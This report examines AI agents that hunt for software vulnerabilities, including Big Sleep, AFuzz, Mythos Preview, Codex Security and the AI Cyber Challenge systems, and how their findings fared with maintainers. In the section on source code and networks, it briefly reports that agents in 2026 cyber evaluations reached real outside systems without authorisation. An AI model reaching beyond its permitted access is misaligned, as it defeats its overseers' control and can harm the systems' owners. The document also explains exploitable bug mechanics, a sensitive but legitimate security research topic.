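Google started with weaker models. Security Boulevard's *Google's Project Naptime Aims for AI-Based Vulnerability Research* (2024) describes a framework meant to let a model follow the "iterative, hypothesis-driven approach" of human researchers. Its successor, Big Sleep, had found its first real vulnerability by November 2024, according to Google's *A summer of security*. The bug was in the database SQLite, and the developers fixed it before it reached a release, according to Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (2024). Big Sleep used Gemini 1.5 Pro and looked for variants of bugs that people had already patched.

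In *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, a comment on the same announcement, Hasnain quotes the team's view that a target-specific fuzzer would probably have been at least as effective.

Google's later claims are larger and harder to check. Google Cloud says it used Big Sleep and intelligence about attackers to identify an SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about and were about to exploit. If so, people had given the agent a valuable lead. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google refused to share any details. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* lists FFmpeg and the image library ImageMagick among the affected projects, and says Google withheld the details at first so that maintainers could fix the bugs. Big Sleep searches for bugs, and a separate Google agent, CodeMender,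 repairs them.

*Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes AFuzz, a more open system built outside Google on the same idea as Big Sleep. The paper points out that Google has not disclosed Big Sleep's architecture, which leaves outsiders little basis for estimating its costs or failures. AFuzz hunts for bugs in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Its "seeds" are reports of old bugs instead of test inputs. One agent works out the cause of the old bug, others look for places where the same mistake could occur and test their ideas, and a last one validates the results.

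One of AFuzz's seeds was a bug that Big Sleep had found in Maglev, one of V8's compilers. Maglev stored the number of inputs to an operation in 16 bits, which can hold values only up to 65,535, and a JavaScript function with enough local variables exceeded that limit. AFuzz found the same mistake in Turboshaft, a different compiler. The program that triggered it was written in WebAssembly, another language that browsers run, and had two branch tables of 33,000 entries each. Together they produce 66,000 inputs, a count the compiler stores as 464. To find this bug, a fuzzer that started from the JavaScript example would have had to turn it into a completely different program in another language.

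In about a month, AFuzz found 40 bugs in V8, three of which were duplicates. Four earned bounties totaling $35,000. The researchers could afford to process only about 750 of the 3,146 old bugs they had collected as seeds, and got roughly one new bug for every 20 processed. In a comparison of designs on 100 seeds, the four-stage version found the most bugs, nine, but a single agent that divided up the work itself performed comparably. For this kind of search, it seems to matter little whether the designers or the model lay out the stages.

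### Better models, same instructions

Anthropic's own tests show how much results depend on the model. Its researchers regularly run their models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in OSS-Fuzz projects and grade the worst crash on five levels, from a basic crash to complete control of what the program does next. The top level is similar to what a Type 1 proof had to show in 2016.

The earlier models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes on the two lowest levels and one on the third. Mythos Preview produced 595 on the two lowest levels, a handful on the third and fourth, and ten on the fifth. Its advantage was much larger at exploitation than at causing minor crashes. In a second test, Anthropic asked models to write exploits for Firefox vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had already found. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview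 succeeded 181 times.

These are Anthropic's results for its own product, on tests it chose. Mythos Preview found a way for a program inside a virtual machine to write to the host computer's memory, but could not turn this into a working exploit.

OpenAI sells a comparable agent, first called Aardvark and now Codex Security. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the agent tries to trigger each suspected vulnerability in an isolated environment, then attaches a patch for a person to review. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes the renamed product as combining an agent's reasoning with automated validation. It can also test suspected vulnerabilities against a running copy of the customer's system, according to The Hacker News (2026).

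The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Codex Security* reports OpenAI's claim that its Codex Security agent scanned more than 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and cut false positives by over 50% during its trial period. The reduction in false positives is hard to interpret without a starting rate, since a fall from 80% to 39% and a fall from 10% to 4% would both qualify. it-daily gives a firmer number, 14 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities).

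### How many of the reports are real?

A sanitizer can confirm whether a reported memory error is real. Carlini and colleagues say that they sent Mozilla, which makes Firefox, 112 bugs found with Opus 4.6, and that all of them were real. Many other bugs do not cause a crash, so someone has to read the report to decide whether the bug is real.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the bugs its models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidate bugs. Six security companies hired by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 6,009 (94.2%) to be valid. The companies' work includes reproducing the bug, assessing its severity and writing a report for the maintainers.

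In calculating the 94.2% figure, reviewers counted a bug as valid even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainers had decided not to fix it because attackers can't normally reach the code. Anthropic also gives priority to findings that look serious, so the other 31,590 candidates may have a different error rate. Of the 5,087 reports the company had sent to maintainers, it sent 3,225 (63%) without outside review, some at the maintainers' request. Anthropic warns that these unreviewed reports may contain false positives.

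Maintainers had patched 629 of the reported bugs, or about 12%. This was twice the share in May, when they had patched 97 of 1,596 (Coopersmith, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). Patches take time, so an unpatched report isn't necessarily false. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme for securing important software, says that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

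In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked the company's public list of findings nearly five months after the programme began. He works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. He doubts the high rate of valid findings because the list had 202 fixed findings and 245 that Anthropic had withdrawn. The comparison is suggestive, but it can't replace the reviewers' figure, since the list also covers reports that no outside company had checked. Among other discrepancies, he found that Anthropic claimed 421 patched findings in its summary at the time, more than double the number on the list.

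His evidence on severity is stronger. Among findings on the list with both ratings, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's first figures were much more favourable. In April, its contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and had confirmed 62.4% as high or critical. Maintainers usually know whether anyone runs the program in a way that exposes a buffer overflow, but the model can detect the overflow without that information.

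Mythos reported five findings in curl. According to Garrity, three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), who maintains curl, stresses in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that there was only one. A community effort soon found more, and SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the next release fixed 18, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity. So Mythos probably missed some vulnerabilities as well as reporting three that didn't exist.

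An accurate scan can also be of little use to a maintainer. After a different AI scan of curl, Stenberg found that 41 of 45 reports identified real problems, but most concerned situations that no user had ever encountered. He calls their severity trivial and says he might reconsider taking part.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objects that the company withholds the details and "just says 'trust us'". Anthropic responds by publishing a hash of each finding, a short fingerprint of the text, and revealing the text once the maintainers have had time to respond. Outsiders can then confirm that Anthropic had the finding on the stated date. Until then, they can't tell whether the finding is any good.

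### Atlantis and Claude Code on the same bugs

*CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a fair comparison between a contest system and an open-ended agent. It tests Atlantis, Claude Code and the paper's own system, Code-Augur, on 39 known bugs from the AI Cyber Challenge. Every tool had the same harnesses, four hours per challenge, 12 processor cores and up to $100 for models. Each tool ran with Sonnet 4.6 and again with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model that anybody can download.

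Agents usually test only the code they suspect, not the code they have decided is safe. Code-Augur tries to correct this by making the agent express its reasons for thinking a piece of code is safe as a check in the program. A fuzzer then looks for an input that breaks the check.

One of the contest's bugs, in the colour-management library Little CMS, shows how recording an agent's assumptions as checks can help a fuzzer. The library compares the number of colour channels in two descriptions of an image, but a wildcard setting skips the comparison. An attacker can then declare 13 channels where the library expects one, and much later the program reads past the end of a 4-byte buffer. An agent that reads the comparison may conclude that the code is safe. If it records "these two numbers are equal" as a check, the fuzzer can expose the mistake by making the numbers differ, without having to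 reach the crash.

| | Code-Augur | Claude Code | Atlantis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known bugs found with Sonnet 4.6 | 33 of 39 | 32 of 39 | 25 of 39 |
| Known bugs found with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29 of 39 | 29 of 39 | 21 of 39 |
| Additional bugs found with Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 12 | 11 |
| Additional bugs found with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| Average model cost of an audit with Sonnet 4.6 | $45 | $16 | $74 |

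Claude Code, prompted to find bugs, beat Atlantis, the winner of the 2025 contest, and its model calls cost about a fifth as much, averaged over this test and a second one. With Sonnet, Atlantis did not find more of the known bugs than Claude Code in any of the nine projects. Luo and colleagues had a stake in Code-Augur's results, but not in whether Claude Code or Atlantis came second.

Two things limit what this gap shows. Four of the seven bugs that separate Claude Code from Atlantis are among the near-identical overflows in shadowsocks. Atlantis also had only 48 core-hours for each scan, while its designers had planned on about 18,000. Such a cut hurts a system built around fuzzers far more than an agent that mostly reads code. The test therefore shows that an agent does better with little computing power, which is what most users have, but not that it would have won the contest.

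Memorised answers probably don't explain the result. The organisers released most of the challenges in May 2026, after Sonnet 4.6 was in use. The exception was nginx, and there Claude Code and Atlantis found the same number of known bugs with Sonnet.

The second test used 24 recently disclosed bugs from real projects, and the gap nearly disappeared. Atlantis failed to run on two of the bugs. With Sonnet, it found nine of the other 22, and Claude Code found ten. Claude Code also found 26 other bugs and Atlantis found 20, but 24 of Claude Code's and 19 of Atlantis's came from a single project, assimp, which reads 3D models. Code-Augur found only eight of the known bugs but 50 additional ones. Of those 50, 37 came from four versions of one program, the GPS service gpsd, so the total may count some bugs more than once.

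Code-Augur's lead in additional bugs suggests that fuzzers remain useful to a capable agent. Using Sonnet, it found 59 of the contest's bugs: 29 by reading code, 21 when the fuzzer made one of the agent's checks fail, and nine by ordinary fuzzing. Code-Augur runs in fixed stages, but agents do the work within them.

Luo and colleagues also ran Code-Augur on real projects without supplying harnesses. It found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities, of which maintainers had fixed or confirmed 16. Some were logic errors that no sanitizer would report. In chisel, a network tunnelling program, a rule that permitted one address could also match other addresses that contained it. Without crashes as evidence, the researchers had to read every report themselves and decide whether the behaviour went against the developers' intent.

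No one seems to have tested Mythos Preview and a 2025 finalist under the same conditions, and their published results measure different things. Mythos Preview is a later model than any the finalists could use. Anthropic's staff chose its targets, and hired experts filtered many of its reports before maintainers saw them. The finalists had fuzzing harnesses, but they also had to write patches and run unattended for six days.

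### Source code and networks

Finding a bug in source code is only one part of attacking an organisation. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the larger task with cyber ranges, which are simulated multi-step attacks. In its May update, Anthropic says that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges. Doing well on a range shows that a model can carry out a long attack, but not that it can find an unknown bug in FFmpeg. Finding new bugs is a separate task, which AFuzz can do in V8 without attacking anyone's machine.

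What an agent can reach also matters, separately from its skill. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents in their 2026 cyber evaluations had reached real outside systems without authorisation. A model reads C equally well in a closed container and on a machine with internet access, but its mistakes can do much more damage on the connected machine. The risk depends on the access the agent actually has, which may be more than its designers intended.

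## What happened when the contest systems met real projects?

The companies that own Big Sleep and Mythos Preview decide who may use them. By contrast, Kathleen Fisher of DARPA explains in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode, that the AI Cyber Challenge finalists had to publish their systems as open source to collect their prize money. According to DARPA's timetable, Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell came out on 8 August 2025, the day of the results, followed by FuzzingBrain two days later and BugBuster and Lacrosse on 24 August. Anybody could download all seven by late September.

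DARPA and ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, also set aside $1.4 million for finalists that got their technology into real software. DARPA's director said the agencies would pay it in $10,000 increments, up to $200,000 per team. According to CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*, a team had to show that its technology was in use in critical infrastructure. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* includes hospital systems in that category. The agencies' announcements don't record how much they have paid.

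The prize targeted patching, the slow part of the process. The finalists took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, but a US health official told the DEF CON audience that health care organizations take an average of 491 days to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in most other industries.

### Why downloading the code was not enough

In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the code of all seven systems and judged them "largely unusable outside their original teams" more than half a year after the contest. Several of these researchers had helped build Atlantis.

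Each system depended on the contest's cloud machines and interface, and the organisers shut that environment down after the final. Atlantis's published code still required more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of cloud storage, and it requested more machines from Microsoft's cloud as it ran. A user without this setup could not run Atlantis on a new project.

Each team had also written its own version of the same supporting services, such as tracking model costs or rebuilding a project with a candidate patch. These services were so closely tied to the analysis that nobody could combine one team's fuzzer with another's patcher without rewriting one of them.

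Chin and colleagues' description of the systems as "largely unusable" is too harsh for Buttercup, because Trail of Bits released both the version that competed and one that runs on a laptop. Their own comparison also lists standalone versions of RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, and a guide to running Artiphishell locally. The abstract that USENIX (2026) published for the paper's conference version in August applies the criticism to "the majority" of the systems instead of all seven.

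Even a system that runs today needs upkeep, because model providers keep changing their services. *OSS-CRS* (2026), slides from the Open Source Security Foundation's community day, describes the released systems as "largely unmaintained".

### Atlantis on one machine

OSS-CRS is a framework for running existing systems, or parts of them, on a user's own computer. It accepts any project set up for OSS-Fuzz, which covers more than 1,000 projects, each with a standard build script and at least one harness. The final also used OSS-Fuzz projects, but the contest code often broke on new ones because it assumed particular tool versions or folder layouts.

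The user writes one configuration file, which lists the systems to run and gives each a number of processor cores, an amount of memory and a spending limit for models. Three commands do the rest:

1. *Prepare* builds each system's own tools, which the user can keep for other projects.
2. *Build-target* compiles the project with whatever instrumentation each system needs.
3. *Run* starts the systems in separate containers and leaves them running until a time limit or until the user stops them.

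The systems cooperate only by exchanging files. When a fuzzer saves a PoV, the framework copies it to a folder that the other systems can read, where a patching system may pick it up. No component assigns work to the others, so if one crashes, the rest keep running.

Chin and colleagues adapted Atlantis's three bug-finding modules for OSS-CRS in a little over eight person-days, most of it spent on configuration, builds and exchanging files. They left out symbolic execution, which had contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the contest, as well as the C module's backup fuzzers and the scheduler that had moved machines between harnesses. The main bug-finding code hardly changed. Atlantis had divided its own machines and money during the final, but in OSS-CRS the user makes most of those decisions in advance.

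The researchers then ran Atlantis on eight projects of between 3,000 and 1.96 million lines of code. Each run had $50 to spend on models and 16 cores for up to 24 hours, about 2% of the core-hours the team had planned for a single scan in the final. Atlantis found ten previously unknown bugs, most of them memory errors in C. The researchers rated three of the ten high severity. When the paper came out in March, maintainers had fixed three bugs, confirmed one and not yet responded about the other six.

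Ten bugs for at most a few hundred dollars of model use is a good return. However, Chin and colleagues report no comparison with an ordinary fuzzer on the same projects, although their framework includes one, so it is unclear how many of the bugs could be found only with the rest of Atlantis. The August abstract lists only seven bugs, one of high severity, in six projects, and doesn't explain the lower numbers. Maintainers may have rejected some reports and downgraded others, and the lower count is safer to use.

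By August the framework also included components from every finalist, so parts of Buttercup now run in it as well as in Trail of Bits' laptop version.

### The fate of the contest's zero-days

OpenSSF asked the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit, to handle the real bugs that the systems had found during the final. OSTIF chose Ada Logics, a security company, to check each bug before any maintainer was told about it. According to OSTIF's account, given in Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, Ada Logics reproduced all 27 candidates after several rounds of testing. That is two more than Zhang and colleagues had counted.

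The bugs were real, but projects did not treat them all as security problems. Some had already disappeared because the project had changed its code. OSS-Fuzz had already found another, which the project had not yet fixed. Others fell outside the project's threat model, which defines the attacks it tries to withstand. Apache POI, for example, tells users in its documentation to "expect any type of Exception when processing documents", so an input that only causes an exception is not a vulnerability there.

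Woeste gives no totals for bugs fixed, rejected or already known, but names six affected projects, including curl and Mongoose. Zhang and colleagues' list places only ten of the 25 zero-days in those six projects, and 13 of the others in POI and PDFBox. PDFBox's maintainers fixed at least one bug that Atlantis had found, so it would be wrong to conclude that all 13 were rejected. Most of the zero-days have no published outcome.

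Some projects fixed their bugs before anyone reported them. Woeste thinks it likely that teams had given these projects the contest's harnesses before Ada Logics finished checking, and that the harnesses led to the same bugs again. This did no apparent damage, but it shows how hard disclosure is to control, because anyone who receives a harness that reaches a bug has much of what they need to find it.

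Woeste suggests that a CRS should read a project's documentation before reporting anything. The systems had no reason to do this in the contest, which counted any crash that could be reproduced through a harness.

### FuzzingBrain writes its own harnesses

FuzzingBrain's team went furthest in replacing what the organisers had supplied. In the campaign after the final, the team used models to study a project's functions and write new harnesses, then ran an ordinary fuzzer on them, typically for more than 20 hours per target.

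A harness is part of the evidence for a bug, so having a model write it introduces a new source of error. Suppose a function requires a valid memory address and every real program gives it one. A harness that passes zero instead will crash the function, and the sanitizer will report an error, but the mistake is in the harness. The team therefore checks that the harness has sound logic, calls the function correctly, starts from a suitable entry point, and doesn't cross a security boundary that no attacker could cross. The team doesn't say how much of this checking people do.

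One find was an overflow in `convert_utf16_to_utf8_safe`, a function in simdutf, a text-conversion library that Node.js and many other programs depend on. The maintainers soon released a fix.

These are the published results for three contest teams. Team Atlanta's figures cover its wider use of OSS-CRS, and the other two teams' figures come from their own systems.

| Team | Bugs reported | Confirmed or fixed | Fixed |
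| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FuzzingBrain, to February 2026 | 62 in 26 projects | 43 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta | 25 in 16 projects | 17 | 9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22, of which 12 concern the Linux kernel | not given | not given |

Woeste's summary of these later finds does not mention Buttercup. People who run it on a laptop don't have to publish what they find, so its use is hard to judge.

FuzzingBrain's team estimates its rate of false reports at below 5%, but maintainers had yet to confirm 19 of the 62 reports. The total also seems to include some minor items. Maintainers of CUPS, a widely used printing system, fixed all six bugs the team reported, but two of them were in `fuzz_array` and `fuzz_ppd_gen_conflicts`, which, judging by their names, are test harnesses rather than parts of the printing system.

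### What maintainers received

Most of what is known about how maintainers reacted comes from the people who sent them bug reports. FuzzingBrain's team says the maintainers of CUPS, simdutf and the data library Apache Avro fixed bugs within days, but those of BlueZ, which handles Bluetooth on Linux, had fixed none of the five reported to them. The team found that maintainers fixed bugs fastest when a report included a small input that reproduced the bug and a proposed patch.

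Chin and colleagues cite two complaints about other AI tools. The curl project closed its bug bounty after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers, and FFmpeg's maintainers objected when Google sent them valid bugs without patches. A contest system reasonably addresses FFmpeg's complaint because it can supply a PoV and a patch. It only partly addresses curl's, because a reproducible crash may still fall outside a project's threat model, as in POI.

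Maintainers also have to check the patches. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, reports that the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-generated patches by hand and found 20% to 40% of them wrong, although they had passed every automatic test. In response, OpenSSF has people examine reports and patches before they reach a project. This protects maintainers, but other people still have to do the work. The contest's 27 zero-days alone required work from Ada Logics, OSTIF, OpenSSF, the organisers and the seven teams.

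### The work that people kept

The contest systems ran for six days without human help because DARPA and its partners did several jobs beforehand and others afterwards. In later campaigns, people still did most of those jobs.

| Job | Who did it after the contest | Evidence of automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing targets | The teams | None reported |
| Writing harnesses | OSS-Fuzz projects, or models in FuzzingBrain's case | Good: confirmed bugs in many projects |
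| Judging severity | The teams, then maintainers | Tools exist, without published results |
| Accepting patches | Researchers, then maintainers | Partial: software can choose among patches |
| Timing disclosure | The teams, OSTIF and maintainers | None reported |

Harness writing has changed the most. The organisers released a harness generator, SHERPA, along with the first four systems. Code-Augur, the agent that Luo and colleagues tested, found new bugs in real projects without supplied harnesses. OSS-CRS users must still write a harness and a build script, or have another tool write them, before using it on a project that is not yet in OSS-Fuzz format.

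FuzzingBrain's team chose targets that were widely used, exposed to attackers and lightly fuzzed. A program could probably rank projects on these measures, but neither this team nor Chin and colleagues describe using one to choose targets.

Developers are working on tools that could help judge severity. Woeste mentions some that use language models to infer a threat model from how data moves through a project, and agents that compare findings with the project's documentation. Either might have caught the POI reports, but Woeste gives no error rates for them, and maintainers have often rated bugs lower than Anthropic's model did.

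OSS-CRS can collect candidate patches from several systems and select the one most likely to be correct. Diecks says this consistently matched or beat the best single system. The patches still need review, and Chin and colleagues read every patch themselves before sending it to a project.

They kept the details of each bug private until the project's maintainers had acknowledged the report. For the three bugs that were fixed, they planned to wait 30 days after the fix came out. A fix doesn't protect users until they install it, and attackers can study the source code change in the meantime.
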